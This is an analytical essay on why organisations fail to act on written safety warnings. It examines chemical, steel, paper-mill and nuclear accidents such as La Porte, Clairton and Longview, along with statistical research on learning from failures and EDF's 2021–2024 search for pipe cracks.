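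Both fans were broken on the night of the accident. One had been out of order since June. Operators had switched off the other on 20 October and marked its repair "urgent". Urgent repairs at La Porte normally took two or three days, but this one had still not been done 26 days later. The CSB thinks working fans probably would not have saved the four workers, because so much gas escaped. But a proper test might have shown how poorly the building protected people, and led DuPont to add better detectors or require breathing equipment.

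The detectors had passed an outside audit in 2007 under a voluntary safety programme run by the chemical industry's trade association. The auditors confirmed that the plant had a detection system but did not ask whether it would warn anyone in time.

### Surveys that asked about the wrong kind of safety

DuPont's corporate standard recommended, but did not require, that each plant regularly assess its process safety culture, and La Porte never did. The plant relied instead on DuPont's Safety Perception Survey, which the company had designed to help reduce injuries. After Texas City, DuPont's consulting branch wrote 13 questions about process safety for the survey, but headquarters chose not to use them at DuPont's own plants. DuPont thus kept the narrow focus on injuries that the Baker Panel had criticised at BP.

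Even so, some staff who answered the 2012 survey commented on larger problems. An operator wrote that some supervisors ignored it when people put production before safety. A member of the professional staff thought that the effort spent on documents might have made the plant less safe. One supervisor defended the managers, saying they made production a low priority. In July 2014 a consultant hired to increase production heard similar worries, including a supervisor's remark that "we just are not as good as we think we are".

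The CSB argues that a proper assessment of process safety culture would probably have made the plant more aware of its weaknesses. This is plausible, but the managers already had the comments and did not act on them, so thirteen more questions would have helped only if someone had been required to respond to the answers.

### Did Belle's lessons reach La Porte?

In 2011 the CSB identified weaknesses in maintenance, alarm handling, incident investigation, emergency communication and hazard recognition behind the Belle accidents. All five recurred at La Porte. These categories are so broad that an investigator could probably find weaknesses in most of them after any chemical accident, so the match is weaker evidence against DuPont than it first appears.

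At both Belle and La Porte, operators dismissed a real gas alarm because they had grown used to alarms, and neither plant properly investigated a warning that came shortly before the deaths. Belle had no good way of telling the emergency services what kind of emergency it had. At La Porte, a guard called them about 45 minutes after the release began and could say only that four people were missing. A second caller, 15 minutes later, still did not know which chemical was involved but assured the emergency operator that it posed no threat to the public. DuPont had nearly five years between the two accidents to change these habits at its other plants, but had not done so at La Porte.

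When the CSB published its *Interim Recommendations to DuPont La Porte, Texas* (2015), DuPont told the Texas Tribune that it "respectfully disagrees" with some of the findings, but would take the recommendations seriously and keep the plant shut until it could restart safely. The company could also fairly point out that the CSB had not compared it with other chemical companies. Three fatal accidents in five years is a bad record, but a company with many hazardous plants will have more accidents than an equally careful company with few.

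DuPont's process safety may have declined, or it may never have been as good as people believed. Some La Porte staff thought it had declined, and one supervisor wrote that the plant's passion for safety had slipped over ten years. But DuPont had known about the better hose material since 1987, when its reputation was at its height. The evidence fits a company that was very good at preventing injuries and writing standards, but less good at checking whether its plants followed those standards.

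DuPont's later changes suggest that it partly accepted this. After the accident, La Porte reviewed the unit's hazards again with a more rigorous method, and employees told the CSB that the new review was producing hundreds of actions that earlier ones had missed. In 2016 DuPont decided not to reopen the unit, citing the market and the cost of restarting. The following year it required every plant to assess its process safety culture, and finally added questions about it to its own survey.

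## US Steel Clairton and the Longview paper mill: known problems left in place

DuPont had detailed safety rules that its plants did not always follow, but at US Steel's Clairton plant in Pennsylvania, workers cleaned valves in a dangerous way for at least three years without a written procedure. Managers knew about the cleaning but do not seem to have recognised it as a hazard, and the company believed that the main federal rule on process safety did not cover the gas in the pipes. An explosion at the plant killed two employees in August 2025. In May 2026, a tank burst at a paper mill in Longview, Washington, and killed 11 people. An inspector had called the tank unfit for service unless repaired ten months earlier, and people in the company discussed the danger but kept the tank in use.

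### How a valve burst at Clairton

Clairton makes coke, a fuel for blast furnaces, by baking coal in rows of ovens called batteries. The coal gives off coke oven gas, which is more than half hydrogen, and the plant burns some of this gas to heat the ovens. Tarry residue collects in the valves and can stop them from closing fully.

The plant's written procedure mentioned low-pressure steam for warming the valves, but steam did not always clear them. When it didn't, the plant had to cancel or extend its maintenance work. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Fatal Coke Oven Gas Explosion at U.S. Steel Clairton Coke Works* (2026), workers began using high-pressure water instead, and one told investigators that this had become the status quo. Managers had approved another procedure that mentioned the water but gave no instructions for using it. As with the draining at La Porte, the method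 solved an immediate problem, so nobody had much reason to review it.

On 11 August 2025 a supervisor arranged for a contractor, MPW, to bring a pump truck and wash a cast-iron valve made in 1953. The valve had two parallel gates and was rated for 50 pounds per square inch, which the truck could exceed. The workers apparently closed the gates while water was still flowing into the space between them. The water could not get out, so the pressure rose until the valve broke. About 19 pounds of gas escaped and exploded, killing two people and injuring 11. The Board reconstructed this sequence from witnesses and the broken valve, because nobody had filmed the work and the valve had no sensors.

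US Steel had held a "hazardous job meeting" two weeks earlier to plan a larger repair that depended on this valve. The plan did not include washing the valve, and none of the people who later washed it attended the meeting. MPW wrote a hazard analysis on the day of the washing, but it covered the usual dangers of water jets, not the pressure inside the valve.

US Steel and MPW could have learned from an accident elsewhere. In February 2010 an explosion during pipe cleaning at the Kleen Energy plant in Connecticut killed six workers. At the Board's urging, the National Fire Protection Association wrote a standard for cleaning flammable-gas pipes. It requires a written procedure, a separate safety review of it, and a cleaning pressure that the pipes can withstand. Neither company had applied the standard to washing valves.

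### The study US Steel decided it did not need

The two people who died were in or near control rooms less than 20 feet above the gas pipes, in buildings that could not withstand an explosion. In 2003 a team reviewing the hazards at Clairton had recommended a siting study, which examines whether occupied buildings are too close to something that could explode. Managers rejected the recommendation in writing, arguing that the federal process safety standard did not explicitly cover the gas system and that the parts of the standard they had chosen to apply were adequate.

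US Steel had reason to reconsider how close people were to the gas pipes after Texas City in 2005, and a much stronger reason in July 2010, when coke oven gas exploded in the basement of another Clairton battery and injured 20 people. The company's investigators focused on why workers had opened a pipe without first shutting off the gas. US Steel then issued rules for hazardous job meetings and set up a programme for isolating pipes. These single-loop fixes were sensible, but they protected people only if every dangerous job went through the system, and the 2025 washing job did not go through it. Moving people further from the pipes would have protected them whatever caused the next leak.

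US Steel's legal argument concerned a standard from the federal workplace safety agency, OSHA. The standard applies to any process containing at least 10,000 pounds of flammable gas, but exempts hydrocarbon fuels that a workplace burns only for its own use. In a 1992 letter, OSHA said that coke oven gas could qualify for this exemption. It withdrew the letter in 2013 because hydrocarbons contain only carbon and hydrogen, while coke oven gas also contains substances such as nitrogen and carbon monoxide. Clairton's process safety manager did not know about the withdrawal, and US Steel was still relying on the letter a month after the explosion.

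After the Board pointed out the change, US Steel argued that the system had held less than 10,000 pounds. It produced a 2010 calculation that gave roughly 7,000 pounds but left out the gas-cleaning unit, although the same pipes run through it. In a 2025 report, the company had told emergency planners that it might have up to 2.5 million pounds of gas on site.

US Steel had a fair legal case in 2003, when OSHA's published view supported it. The case has been much weaker since 2013, and OSHA cited the company under the standard after the explosion. US Steel contested the citations, and the dispute was still open in August 2026. But the legal threshold was a poor guide to whether the control rooms were safe. The amount of gas that escaped was smaller than the threshold by a factor of

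10,000 ÷ 19 ≈ 526.

After the Board's report, US Steel said it had standardised how it cleans valves, improved its reviews of changes and trained its staff. It is evaluating the Board's recommendations. In Chemical Processing's *Lessons from the 2025 Clairton Coke Explosion* (2026), a union officer says a hazardous-job meeting about another cracked valve took seven hours instead of the usual one hour.

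The company's response on siting is less encouraging. By December 2025 it had rebuilt the damaged pipes in much the same place. It also chose, without a siting study, to move control-room staff to a building about 100 feet away, on the grounds that the explosion had not physically affected that building. People who were inside it at the time told the U.S. Chemical Safety Board that the blast had blown out the windows. Four other battery units at Clairton have occupied buildings near gas pipes, so the Board recommended a study of the whole site. It also asked Nippon Steel North America, which had bought US Steel two months before the explosion, to audit process safety throughout the organisation.

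### The tank at Longview

The Longview mill belongs to Nippon Dynawave Packaging, a subsidiary of Nippon Paper, which is a different company from Nippon Steel. The mill stored white liquor, a hot caustic liquid that breaks down wood, in a steel tank called G Tank that could hold 1.2 million gallons. The mill's previous owner built the tank in 1987 in a courtyard surrounded by workshops and offices because there was space there.

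The warnings started well before the July 2025 inspection. Infobae's *Multan por más de USD 10 millones a Nippon Dynawave* (2026) cites a Seattle Times report about an internal email sent 20 months before the accident. According to the email, the thinned walls needed repair, but the decision depended on budget and production. The later entries below come from the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's interim account, *Fatal Tank Failure at Nippon Dynawave Packaging Company* (2026).

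| Date | Finding | Company's response |
|---|---|---|
| About September 2024 | Thinned walls needed repair | Decision left to depend on budget and production |
| July 2025 | Lower walls below the minimum safe thickness; "not fit for continued service" unless repaired | Scheduled more inspections and kept using the tank normally |
| October 2025 | Large areas still too thin | No repair or lower limit on the liquid |
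| February 2026 | Large areas still too thin | No repair or lower limit on the liquid |

The inspection contractor, Applied Technical Services, had recommended in July that the company examine the tank from the inside and repair the three lowest rings of the wall. The two later inspections only measured the wall's thickness from the outside again, which could confirm the problem but not establish how much repair the tank needed. TEPCO had similarly asked for another tsunami study while leaving Fukushima Daiichi unchanged.

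Under an industry standard that the mill had adopted in its own procedures, a company whose tank walls are too thin must repair the tank, retire it or store less liquid in it. Storing less helps because the stress in the wall depends on the depth of liquid above. For a thin round tank, it is roughly

stress = ρ × g × h × r ÷ t,

where ρ is the liquid's density, g is gravity, h is the depth, r is the tank's radius and t is the wall's thickness. Suppose that corrosion has left the lowest ring with three-quarters of the thickness it needs when the tank is full. (This figure is invented.) Keeping the tank no more than three-quarters full would bring the stress there back to the permitted level. The company could have set such a limit within days, though it would have lost some of the space it needed for liquor when another part of the mill stopped unexpectedly.

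On 26 May 2026 another part of the mill did stop unexpectedly. A fault at about 1:55 a.m. led operators to shut down the vessel that used the liquor, but liquor kept flowing into G Tank. By 6:22 the tank was about 90% full. It burst at about 7:09, releasing about 900,000 gallons, while maintenance staff were waiting in the workshops for their morning meetings. The company's radio call for medical help did not mention white liquor. One rescuer waded into the liquid thinking it was water and suffered serious burns.

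### Who knew about the tank

The Washington State Department of Labor & Industries released its findings on 20 November 2026. It said Nippon Dynawave had received three reports on the tank between August 2025 and February 2026 (*Nippon Dynawave faces $10 million in state penalties*, 2026). Emails and internal documents showed that people at the company knew about the thin walls and discussed what to do, including the options in the industry standard, but the company did none of what they discussed. The department's director said that both staff and consultants had been raising alarms.

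Someone very likely recognised the hazard, since the options under discussion included taking the tank out of service. But someone with authority to act had to recognise it. The department's announcement does not name the people who received the reports or took part in the discussions, so it is unclear from the announcement whether a manager who could have stopped the tank refused to do so or whether the question never reached such a person. It is also unclear whether Nippon Paper's headquarters in Tokyo knew, and whether anyone had warned the people who worked beside the tank. Scripps News (2026) reported that the workers' union had asked in August how the company had communicated and evaluated the findings.

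The company replied in November that the state's report did not establish the root cause. The Board is still investigating how the tank failed, but the state has concluded that the pressure of the liquid exceeded the strength of the thinned walls. Even if the Board finds that something else contributed, the company had enough information in August 2025 to justify lowering the liquid level.

The state fined the company $9.18 million for 75 violations, including one for each of the 43 weeks the tank stayed in use after the first report. It also found that the company had failed to regularly inspect the insides of 14 tanks or deal with problems found in outside inspections. The state will refer the case for possible criminal prosecution. The company has 15 working days to appeal after receiving the citations, according to PaperAge's *L&I Publishes Damning Report After 6-Month Investigation of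 Nippon Dynawave Tank Rupture* (2026).

The state had been much more lenient before the accident. PBS's *Records show history of safety complaints* reports that it had investigated more than a dozen safety complaints at the mill since 2018 and issued almost $7,000 in fines. KIRO 7's *L&I* (2026) reports that an inspection opened in early March 2026 found a similar weakness on a different tank, an ammonia tank whose safety inspections the mill had not documented. In July the state opened inspections at Washington's two other mills of the same type and planned a wider check of large chemical tanks. Nippon Dynawave has only one American mill, so the regulator was better placed than the company to take the lesson to other mills nearby.

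### Opening the wrong pipe

Maintenance workers sometimes open a pipe or vessel that is still in use because it resembles the one they were supposed to open. Chemical Processing describes three cases from the Board's reports. In October 2024, contractors at PEMEX's refinery in Deer Park, Texas, opened a joint on a pipe full of pressurised hydrogen sulphide instead of a nearby section that had been cleared. More than 27,000 pounds of the toxic gas escaped, and two of the contractors died. In 2025, contractors at a refinery in Martinez, California, opened a joint on a live system and started a fire that caused an estimated $924 million in damage. The same year, a worker in Freeport, Texas, took apart equipment on a live chlorine system, releasing about 8,000 pounds of chlorine and causing one serious injury.

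A single site may see this mistake too rarely to treat it as a pattern. As an invented example, suppose a refinery opens 2,000 pipe joints a year and workers choose the wrong one once in 20,000 jobs. The refinery would average one such mistake every ten years, while 100 refineries like it would average ten every year. Many of these mistakes would do no harm because the pipe happened to be empty, and staff might never report them.

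The Board learns of more of these mistakes because companies must report serious accidental releases to it. Its four volumes of incident reports cover 81 serious incidents in 31 states. But they leave out jobs that went well, so they cannot show how often workers open the wrong equipment or whether the problem is getting worse.

After Deer Park, the Board asked the American Society of Mechanical Engineers to write guidance on marking equipment before anyone opens it. A clear mark on the right joint would probably have helped at Deer Park and Martinez. At Freeport, somebody had isolated and tagged the piping incorrectly, so the worker also needed a second person to check the tags or a test to confirm the pipe was empty.

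### What the Board can and cannot do

Congress created the Chemical Safety Board in 1990, and the board began work in 1998. It can investigate accidental chemical releases that kill people, seriously injure them or do substantial damage, publish its findings and recommend changes. It cannot fine a company, close a plant or order anyone to follow its advice. Courts cannot admit its conclusions as evidence in lawsuits seeking damages for the accident.

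When a company ignores the Board, the Board can only send letters and publicise the lack of a reply. This happened with Yenkin-Majestic, a resin maker in Columbus, Ohio, where an explosion in April 2021 killed one employee and put eight in hospital. The Board made five recommendations in November 2023 and wrote to the company in December. Processing Magazine reports that the Board got no substantive answer despite repeated attempts, including another letter in February 2026. On 1 September 2026 the company pleaded guilty to federal criminal charges over the explosion. The Board wrote again nine days later and got no response.

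The Board can have a wider effect when it persuades other organisations to change their standards, as it did after Texas City and Kleen Energy. A standard can reach companies that have never had an accident, although Clairton shows that companies may not apply it. The Board also tracks whether recipients have acted on its recommendations. According to its *Status Change Summary*, the recommendation that US Steel write a procedure for washing valves is open.

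In 2025 the Trump administration proposed abolishing the Board, but it was still operating in August 2026, when its members approved the Clairton report (Messer, 2026, *Board Action Report*). If the Board closed, OSHA and the states could still punish violations, but OSHA's case over Clairton depends partly on whether its standard covers coke oven gas. The Board, by contrast, could criticise the location of the control rooms whether or not it broke a rule.

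## What the industrial cases share, where they differ, and what statistics add

In every case from Three Mile Island to Longview, somebody had described the danger in writing before the accident, but the warnings stopped at different points. For each of twelve cases, the table below shows the first step in the learning chain that clearly failed. For Three Mile Island and Macondo, "headquarters" means the supplier or contractor that held the warning.

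| Case | First step to fail | What headquarters knew | What outside oversight did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Sending the lesson to other sites | The reactor's vendor had Dunn's memo | The NRC passed similar warnings mainly to people dealing with future plants |
| Millstone, 1996 | Recognising the hazard | Management knew of the problems the NRC later listed | NRC staff knew of the fuel transfers but did not check the licence |
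| ComEd, 1997 | Recognising the hazard | It had documents describing most of the weaknesses | The NRC knew for years and concentrated on the worst stations |
| Davis-Besse, 2002 | Applying a lesson from elsewhere | Unclear; some managers knew that deposits remained | The NRC rated the plant's control of boric acid satisfactory |
| TEPCO's false records, 2002 | Reporting | Unclear | The regulator took two years to make a tip-off public |
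| Texas City, 2005 | Recognising the hazard | It watched injury rates, although HSE had told it to measure major hazards | OSHA cited a similar vent stack in 1992, then withdrew the citation |
| Macondo, 2010 | Sending the lesson to other sites | Transocean's executives had discussed the North Sea near miss | The industry's lobbying body had let drilling standards weaken |
| Fukushima Daiichi, 2011 | Recognising the hazard | It had the 15.7-metre estimate from 2008 | The regulator gave way in 2002 when TEPCO resisted a tsunami calculation |
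| DuPont La Porte, 2014 | Recognising the hazard | It had the federal findings on Belle from 2011 | An industry audit checked that gas detectors existed, not that they would warn anyone |
| BP Toledo, 2022 | Fixing the cause | BP had investigated similar overflows at Texas City and Whiting | The Chemical Safety Board had published a full account of Texas City |
| Clairton, 2025 | Recognising the hazard | Managers had rejected a siting study in 2003 | OSHA withdrew the legal reading US Steel relied on, but the plant's safety manager did not know |
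| Longview, 2026 | Fixing the cause | People in the company discussed the thin walls; what Tokyo knew is unclear | The state had issued almost $7,000 in fines since 2018 |

Some of these entries are judgement calls. Recognition failed first in six of the twelve cases, or in nine if we include Longview, Babcock & Wilcox and Davis-Besse, where arguably nobody with enough authority recognised the hazard.

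### Patterns and their exceptions

In several cases, managers asked for proof of the danger and changed nothing while they waited. Babcock & Wilcox left two engineering questions unanswered, TEPCO commissioned a study, and Nippon Dynawave ordered more measurements of a tank that had already failed inspection. Each could have taken a cheap temporary measure. For example, Babcock & Wilcox could have issued an interim instruction, TEPCO could have placed a spare generator on higher ground, and Nippon Dynawave could have lowered the liquid level in the tank.

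This pattern does not fit Texas City, La Porte or Clairton, where nobody asked for proof because overfilling the tower, draining the pipe and washing the valves had become ordinary work. A rule requiring a temporary precaution while a study continues would have helped at Fukushima but not at La Porte, where there was no study. La Porte needed somebody from outside the unit to ask why operators were draining a pipe by hand every day.

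High electricity output falsely reassured senior people at Davis-Besse, and low injury rates did the same at BP, DuPont and Transocean. ComEd is an exception, since the NRC had publicly listed its stations as poor performers for years. BP's local managers at Texas City were not reassured either.

Pressure to save money or keep producing contributed to failures at Millstone, Davis-Besse, Texas City and Longview, and probably at TEPCO. But HSE found no evidence that low spending caused the three incidents at Grangemouth, and the hoses at Belle were not replaced because of a software gap. More money would not have fixed that gap unless somebody had known to look for it.

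A company's structure is a poor guide to whether it had an accident. Accidents happened at BP, which largely let its refineries run themselves, at DuPont, which had detailed corporate standards, and at Nippon Dynawave, which had only one American mill. Outside oversight had a mixed record. Regulators often had some of the important facts and did not act on them, but the NRC's demand for inspections after Oconee led to the discovery at Davis-Besse, and Japan's new regulator kept Kashiwazaki-Kariwa closed over security failures that had not hurt anyone.

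### What other comparisons found

In *Improving resilience to major safety events by analysing case studies*, published by the Royal Academy of Engineering, Taylor, Carhart and colleagues reviewed the official investigations of twelve disasters between 1994 and 2006. These included Davis-Besse and Texas City, but also a collapsed ferry walkway, a railway accident and the loss of the shuttle Columbia. They sorted the findings into ten themes and judged how important each was in each disaster. They rated leadership, safety culture, risk assessment and oversight as significant in all twelve. Reporting and learning was significant in nine and a contributing factor in the other three.

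The agreement with the industrial cases above is less impressive than it looks. Of the 120 combinations of disaster and theme, five did not apply because contractors were not involved in the causes. The researchers marked 103 of the other 115 (90%) as significant. When a checklist finds almost everything wrong in almost every disaster, a manager can't use it to decide which weakness to fix first. The researchers had also chosen disasters partly because investigators had looked closely at organisation and culture, so the problems found there are unsurprising.

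Their work on remedies is more useful. A shorter account, the University of Bristol's *Minimising the Risks of Major Industrial Accidents*, warns that a campaign for more reporting can backfire. More reports lead to more investigations and corrective actions. If staff cannot keep up, they complete fewer of the actions, and people stop reporting because they see no result. A company that wants more reports therefore has to provide people to deal with them.

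The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has studied a broader set of events, the major chemical accidents and some near misses that European governments report to it. In *Analysing accidents and lessons learned*, Wood (2018) reviewed the lessons recorded in 108 reports of events from 2011 to 2017. About 40% drew only technical lessons, such as "there was a hole in the tank". Most of the rest also considered the site's safety management, and only 18 reached organisational causes such as staffing or corporate leadership. Finnish reports stood out for their depth, which Wood attributes to a standard template with questions about such causes. Others could easily copy this template, although only a few of the reports came from Finland.

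Wood, Koutelos and colleagues argue in a later paper, *Learning Lessons from Chemical Incidents* (2022), that the chemical industry collects lessons well but uses them poorly. They list four recent accidents, at Tarragona in Spain, Rouen in France, Ludwigshafen in Germany and West in Texas, for which the relevant lessons were plain and already public. At Tarragona these included where to put a control room, a lesson US Steel had also not applied at Clairton.

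Wood and colleagues report that accident databases are hard to use for several reasons, including different languages, incompatible categories and shallow reports. They suggest that AI tools could help people search the databases. Better searching would help a company that doesn't know a hazard exists, but it would have made little difference in most of the twelve industrial cases, where somebody in the company already had the relevant facts.

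Wood and colleagues also blame "command and control" leadership, which they say discourages people from questioning procedures. The Millstone case supports this view. Belle and Texas City are partly evidence against it, because staff there had drifted away from sound procedures and nobody had enforced them. Wood and colleagues accept that both questioning and enforcement are necessary and argue for a balance, but they do not say how a company could tell that it had too much of either.

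### The trouble with studying only failures

All of these comparisons, including the table of twelve cases, cover only companies that had accidents. They show what those companies had in common, but not whether companies without accidents had it too.

Suppose that there are 1,000 hazardous sites, that ten have a serious accident in a decade, and that investigators find an ignored written warning at all ten. (These figures are invented.) If only 100 of the other 990 sites had also ignored such a warning, then ignoring one is a very bad sign:

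10 ÷ (10 + 100) ≈ 9% of sites that ignored a warning had an accident, and none of the others did.

But if 900 of the other 990 sites also ignored a warning, only about 1.1% of the sites that ignored one had an accident. Even if ignoring warnings had no connection with accidents, all ten accidents would happen at such sites about 39% of the time (0.91¹⁰). An investigator who visits only the ten accident sites cannot tell these two situations apart.

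The choice of cases also biases which step seems to fail. An accident is recognised as a missed warning only if somebody wrote the warning down and an investigator found it. When staff notice a fault and say nothing, there is often no document to find, and the accident looks like a surprise. Studying documented missed warnings therefore makes reporting look more reliable than it is, and makes recognition look like the main problem.

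Comparisons with similar sites that did better are more informative. Tokai Daini's operator raised a wall after a new tsunami estimate, while TEPCO did not. Byron and Braidwood performed better than LaSalle and Zion under the same owner, and Cherry Point had a more open atmosphere than Texas City under the same BP executives. These comparisons are few and imperfect, but they include the sites where nothing happened. Statistical studies can include hundreds of sites.

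### Do companies learn from accidents on average?

Airlines are well suited to statistical study because they must report accidents and the number of flights is known. *Learning from Complexity* (Haunschild and Sullivan, 2002) studied American airlines from 1983 to 1997, using 1,781 observations, each covering one airline in one year. It tested whether an airline's past accidents and incidents predicted its later rate, allowing for its size, age and profits.

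Airlines whose past events had more varied causes went on to have fewer events. A typical difference in variety (one standard deviation) was associated with about 1.7 fewer accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures. This is a large difference, given that the more specialised half of the airlines averaged 7.4 and the less specialised half 2.8. One executive gave an example of how variety might help. A pilot took off without removing ice, and in the same year mechanics forgot to replace covers on two engines, which then lost their oil. The airline could have blamed either event alone on a careless individual, but the two together led it to notice that it was pushing everybody to leave on time.

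Haunschild and Sullivan also tested whether an airline that had had an accident from a particular cause was less likely to have another from the same cause. They found this only for simple accidents with a single cause. If this holds in other industries, it helps to explain why so little changed after nine stuck valves at Babcock & Wilcox plants and eight vent stack incidents at Texas City. A repeated failure gets the same explanation each time, and that explanation may be wrong.

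Specialist airlines, which serve a narrow market, benefited from variety in their own events. The large general carriers did not, but their rates fell as the whole industry gained experience. This may mean large companies are better at learning from others, but the researchers measured industry experience by total miles flown, which rises every year. They acknowledge that better aircraft and new regulations could equally explain the result. They also note that a fall in recorded pilot errors may mean only that investigators had become less inclined to blame pilots.

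Dahlin and Baum (2007), in *Aspiration performance and railroads' patterns of learning from train wrecks and crashes*, analysed the accident costs of large American freight railways from 1975 to 2001. A railway whose accident rate was close to the level it aimed for benefited mainly from its own experience. When the rate was further from that level, the railway benefited less from its own experience and more from that of others. A company that is meeting its safety target may therefore be the least likely to learn from another company's accident. This resembles the situation at Millstone when the plant had a good reputation.

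*My Accident or Yours*, a later paper by Dahlin and Baum on the same industry, distinguishes four ways of learning from accidents. A railway can analyse its own accidents, copy what another railway did after one, adopt an outside investigator's recommendations, or follow new rules that a regulator has based on patterns across the industry. They stress that investigators and regulators are important when companies learn from others. The American nuclear industry reached the same view about third parties when it set up INPO.

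The best-known result comes from *Failing to learn* (Madsen and Desai, 2010), which used records of orbital launches worldwide from 1957 to 2004. It found that launch organisations learned more from failures than from successes, and that the size of a failure affected how much they learned from it. Knowledge gained from success was also lost more quickly, according to the University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010).

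This is an encouraging result, but there is a serious problem with the method. Studies of this kind typically estimate something like

chance of failure = a + b × (past successes) + c × (past failures).

If c is negative, failures seem to make later failures less likely, and researchers interpret this as learning. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* shows that the formula tends to give a negative c even when nobody has learned anything. Even if an organisation fails purely by chance, its count of successes rises between one failure and the next while its count of past failures stays the same, and each such run ends with a failure. The formula therefore links a high count of successes with failing, so b is positive. Since the true failure rate is not rising, c has to be negative to offset b.

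The paper demonstrates the problem using random numbers and then data on American liver transplants. The standard formula suggested that hospitals learned from patients' deaths, but it showed about twice as much "learning" when a computer assigned the deaths at random. A better method tests whether the outcome of one operation affects the next few. In 111,719 transplants, when a patient died within a day of the operation, the next patient's risk was slightly higher, not lower.

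The paper does not claim to refute the airline, railway and rocket studies, which differ from the simple formula in various ways. Its own test can also miss slow learning, since a hospital that spends six months changing its procedures after a death would show no improvement in the next ten operations. Still, the claim that organisations learn more from failure than from success now rests on weaker evidence than its popularity suggests. The paper's criticism applies less directly to the airline result about varied causes, because that result concerns the kind of events rather than their number, although airlines with more events will tend to have more varied ones.

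### Owners, regulators and nuclear safety

American nuclear plants offer a cleaner comparison. Around 2000, utilities sold about half of their reactors to companies that competed in open electricity markets, and many people feared that the new owners would neglect safety. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared how safety changed at the sold reactors and at the others over the same years. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any trend that affected all reactors equally.

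Safety seemed to improve at the sold reactors, with fewer unplanned power changes, fires and serious enforcement actions, and less radiation exposure for workers. Hausman suggests that the new owners took more care because they lost more money when a reactor stopped. The estimates are imprecise because such events are rare. Hausman also warns that nobody can measure the risk of a catastrophe directly, and that the incentive works only while a strong regulator can shut unsafe plants.

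Five years later, Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, analysed unplanned emergency shutdowns, correcting what they considered errors in the data and method. The effect became much smaller, and was no longer statistically significant without 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) responded in *Comment*. Because the result's significance depends on those two years, it is safer to conclude that the sales did not visibly harm safety than that they improved it.

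The evidence for an effect on output is stronger. Davis and Wolfram's *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* found that output rose by about 10% as a few large owners took over reactors, and *Electricity Market Deregulation and Environmental Regulation* (2019) reproduced the increase with more years of data. Exelon's high output was therefore part of a wider trend.

Two other studies suggest that demands from a regulator can help. In 1988 the NRC required every plant to carry out a probabilistic risk assessment, which lists the ways an accident could develop and estimates the chance of each. *Managing Safety‐Related Disruptions* uses more than 25,000 monthly event reports from 101 reactors between 1985 and 1998. After a plant submitted its assessment, safety-related disruptions fell by between 8% and 27% a month, and the rate of recurring events fell by 42%. The fall in recurring events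 is especially relevant because it is close to a direct measure of learning. The calculation allows for general trends, but plants were changing much else in those years, so the assessments may not explain all of the improvement. ComEd and Millstone declined during the same period, so the average improvement across the industry evidently did not extend to every company.

*Uranium Triangle* (2022) examines an earlier stage, licensing. Reactors that had longer reviews before they could operate later reported fewer safety events, even after allowing for many other differences. Perhaps longer reviews caught more faults. But whatever made a review longer, such as stricter rules for newer designs, could also have affected later safety, and no set of controls can fully rule this out.

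### The French search for cracks

Standard designs should make learning easier, because a lesson from one plant applies directly to the next. Lester and McCabe (1993), in *The Effect of Industrial Structure on Learning by Doing*, compared how reactors performed in France and the United States as operators gained experience. France had built many reactors to a few standard designs and usually put several on one site. The United States had many designs and many small utilities with a single reactor. Lester and McCabe concluded that both differences substantially reduced the performance of American plants. They measured operating performance, not safety. ComEd, which had at least two reactors at most of its stations, is an exception.

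Électricité de France (EDF), which runs all of France's reactors, faced a severe test of standardisation in 2021. During a ten-yearly inspection at Civaux 1, ultrasound showed possible cracks near welds in the pipes that supply emergency cooling water to the reactor. *Stress Corrosion Cracking in French Reactors* (Simon, 2024), a presentation by an official of the French nuclear regulator, ASN, describes the discovery as accidental. EDF told ASN on 21 October and cut out pieces of pipe for laboratory analysis, according to ASN's *Stress corrosion phenomenon detected on the safety injection system of Civaux NPP* (2021). The cause was stress corrosion, in which metal under strain cracks in water that would not otherwise harm it.

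EDF began checking other reactors before it had a complete explanation. In November it shut Civaux 2 early and found similar signs. In mid-December it stopped the two reactors at Chooz, the only others of the same design. France's nuclear safety institute, IRSN, supported the decision in *Detection of cracks in pipes of the emergency core cooling system* (2021) because nobody could rule out a fault common to the design. The shutdowns left all four of France's newest and largest operating reactors idle at the start of winter. EDF's shares fell 13% on the news, according to Global Construction Review's *EDF shuts down reactors on discovery of pipe defects*.

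The search then spread to older designs. ASN's *Stress corrosion phenomenon detected on Civaux 1 and 2* (2022) records that by the end of January 2022 EDF had also found the cracking at Penly 1, a smaller type of reactor. In February EDF gave the regulator calculations to show that the cracked pipes were still strong enough, and ASN asked for deeper analysis (ASN, 2022). Nuclear Engineering International reported that by May, 12 of France's 56 reactors were shut down and under inspection for cracks, although not all of them turned out to have any.

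Meanwhile, to work out where cracks were likely, the laboratories examined nearly 70 welds from eight reactors and concluded that the main factors were the shape of the pipes and the stresses from heat, according to World Nuclear News' *Regulator approves EDF's plan for checking corrosion issues*. EDF could then inspect the most vulnerable pipes first and plan checks for all its reactors. In February 2024, ASN was still describing an inspection programme that would run to 2026.

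The search for cracks was very expensive for EDF. The company expected the first shutdowns alone to lose about 1 terawatt-hour by the end of 2021 (NucNet's *EDF shuts down Chooz reactors following discovery of pipe faults at Civaux* (2021)). In 2022 its French reactors produced about 279 terawatt-hours, against 361 the year before, and it lost €17.9 billion. The cracks caused only part of this, because maintenance postponed during the pandemic also kept reactors shut and the government had capped electricity prices. But EDF took reactors out of service for the search during a European energy crisis, whereas FENOC had bargained for a few more weeks of operation when all the similar reactors had cracks.

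Nuclear Engineering International called the affair an illustration of the "mixed blessings" of building reactors in series. Some simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose that any design has a 5% chance of containing a particular serious fault. (This figure is invented.) With 56 reactors, the average number affected is the same whether they share one design or each have their own:

56 × 0.05 = 2.8.

Suppose each of France's 56 reactors has a 5% chance of having a particular fault. If every reactor is different, there is a 94% chance that at least one has the fault, and finding it there reveals little about the others. If they are all alike, there is a 95% chance that none has it and a 5% chance that all 56 do. Finding the fault in one reactor then shows that the others have it too, and the same repair method works on all of them, but the country may have to do without many of its reactors at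 once. France is between these extremes because its reactors belong to several series.

EDF could act more easily than most of the companies in the table because its evidence was cracked metal rather than a calculation or a memo, it owned every reactor that might have the fault, and the regulator was watching closely. The case shows that a company can apply a lesson across its whole fleet, but nobody knows whether doing so prevented an accident, since the pipes might not have broken if EDF had kept the reactors running.

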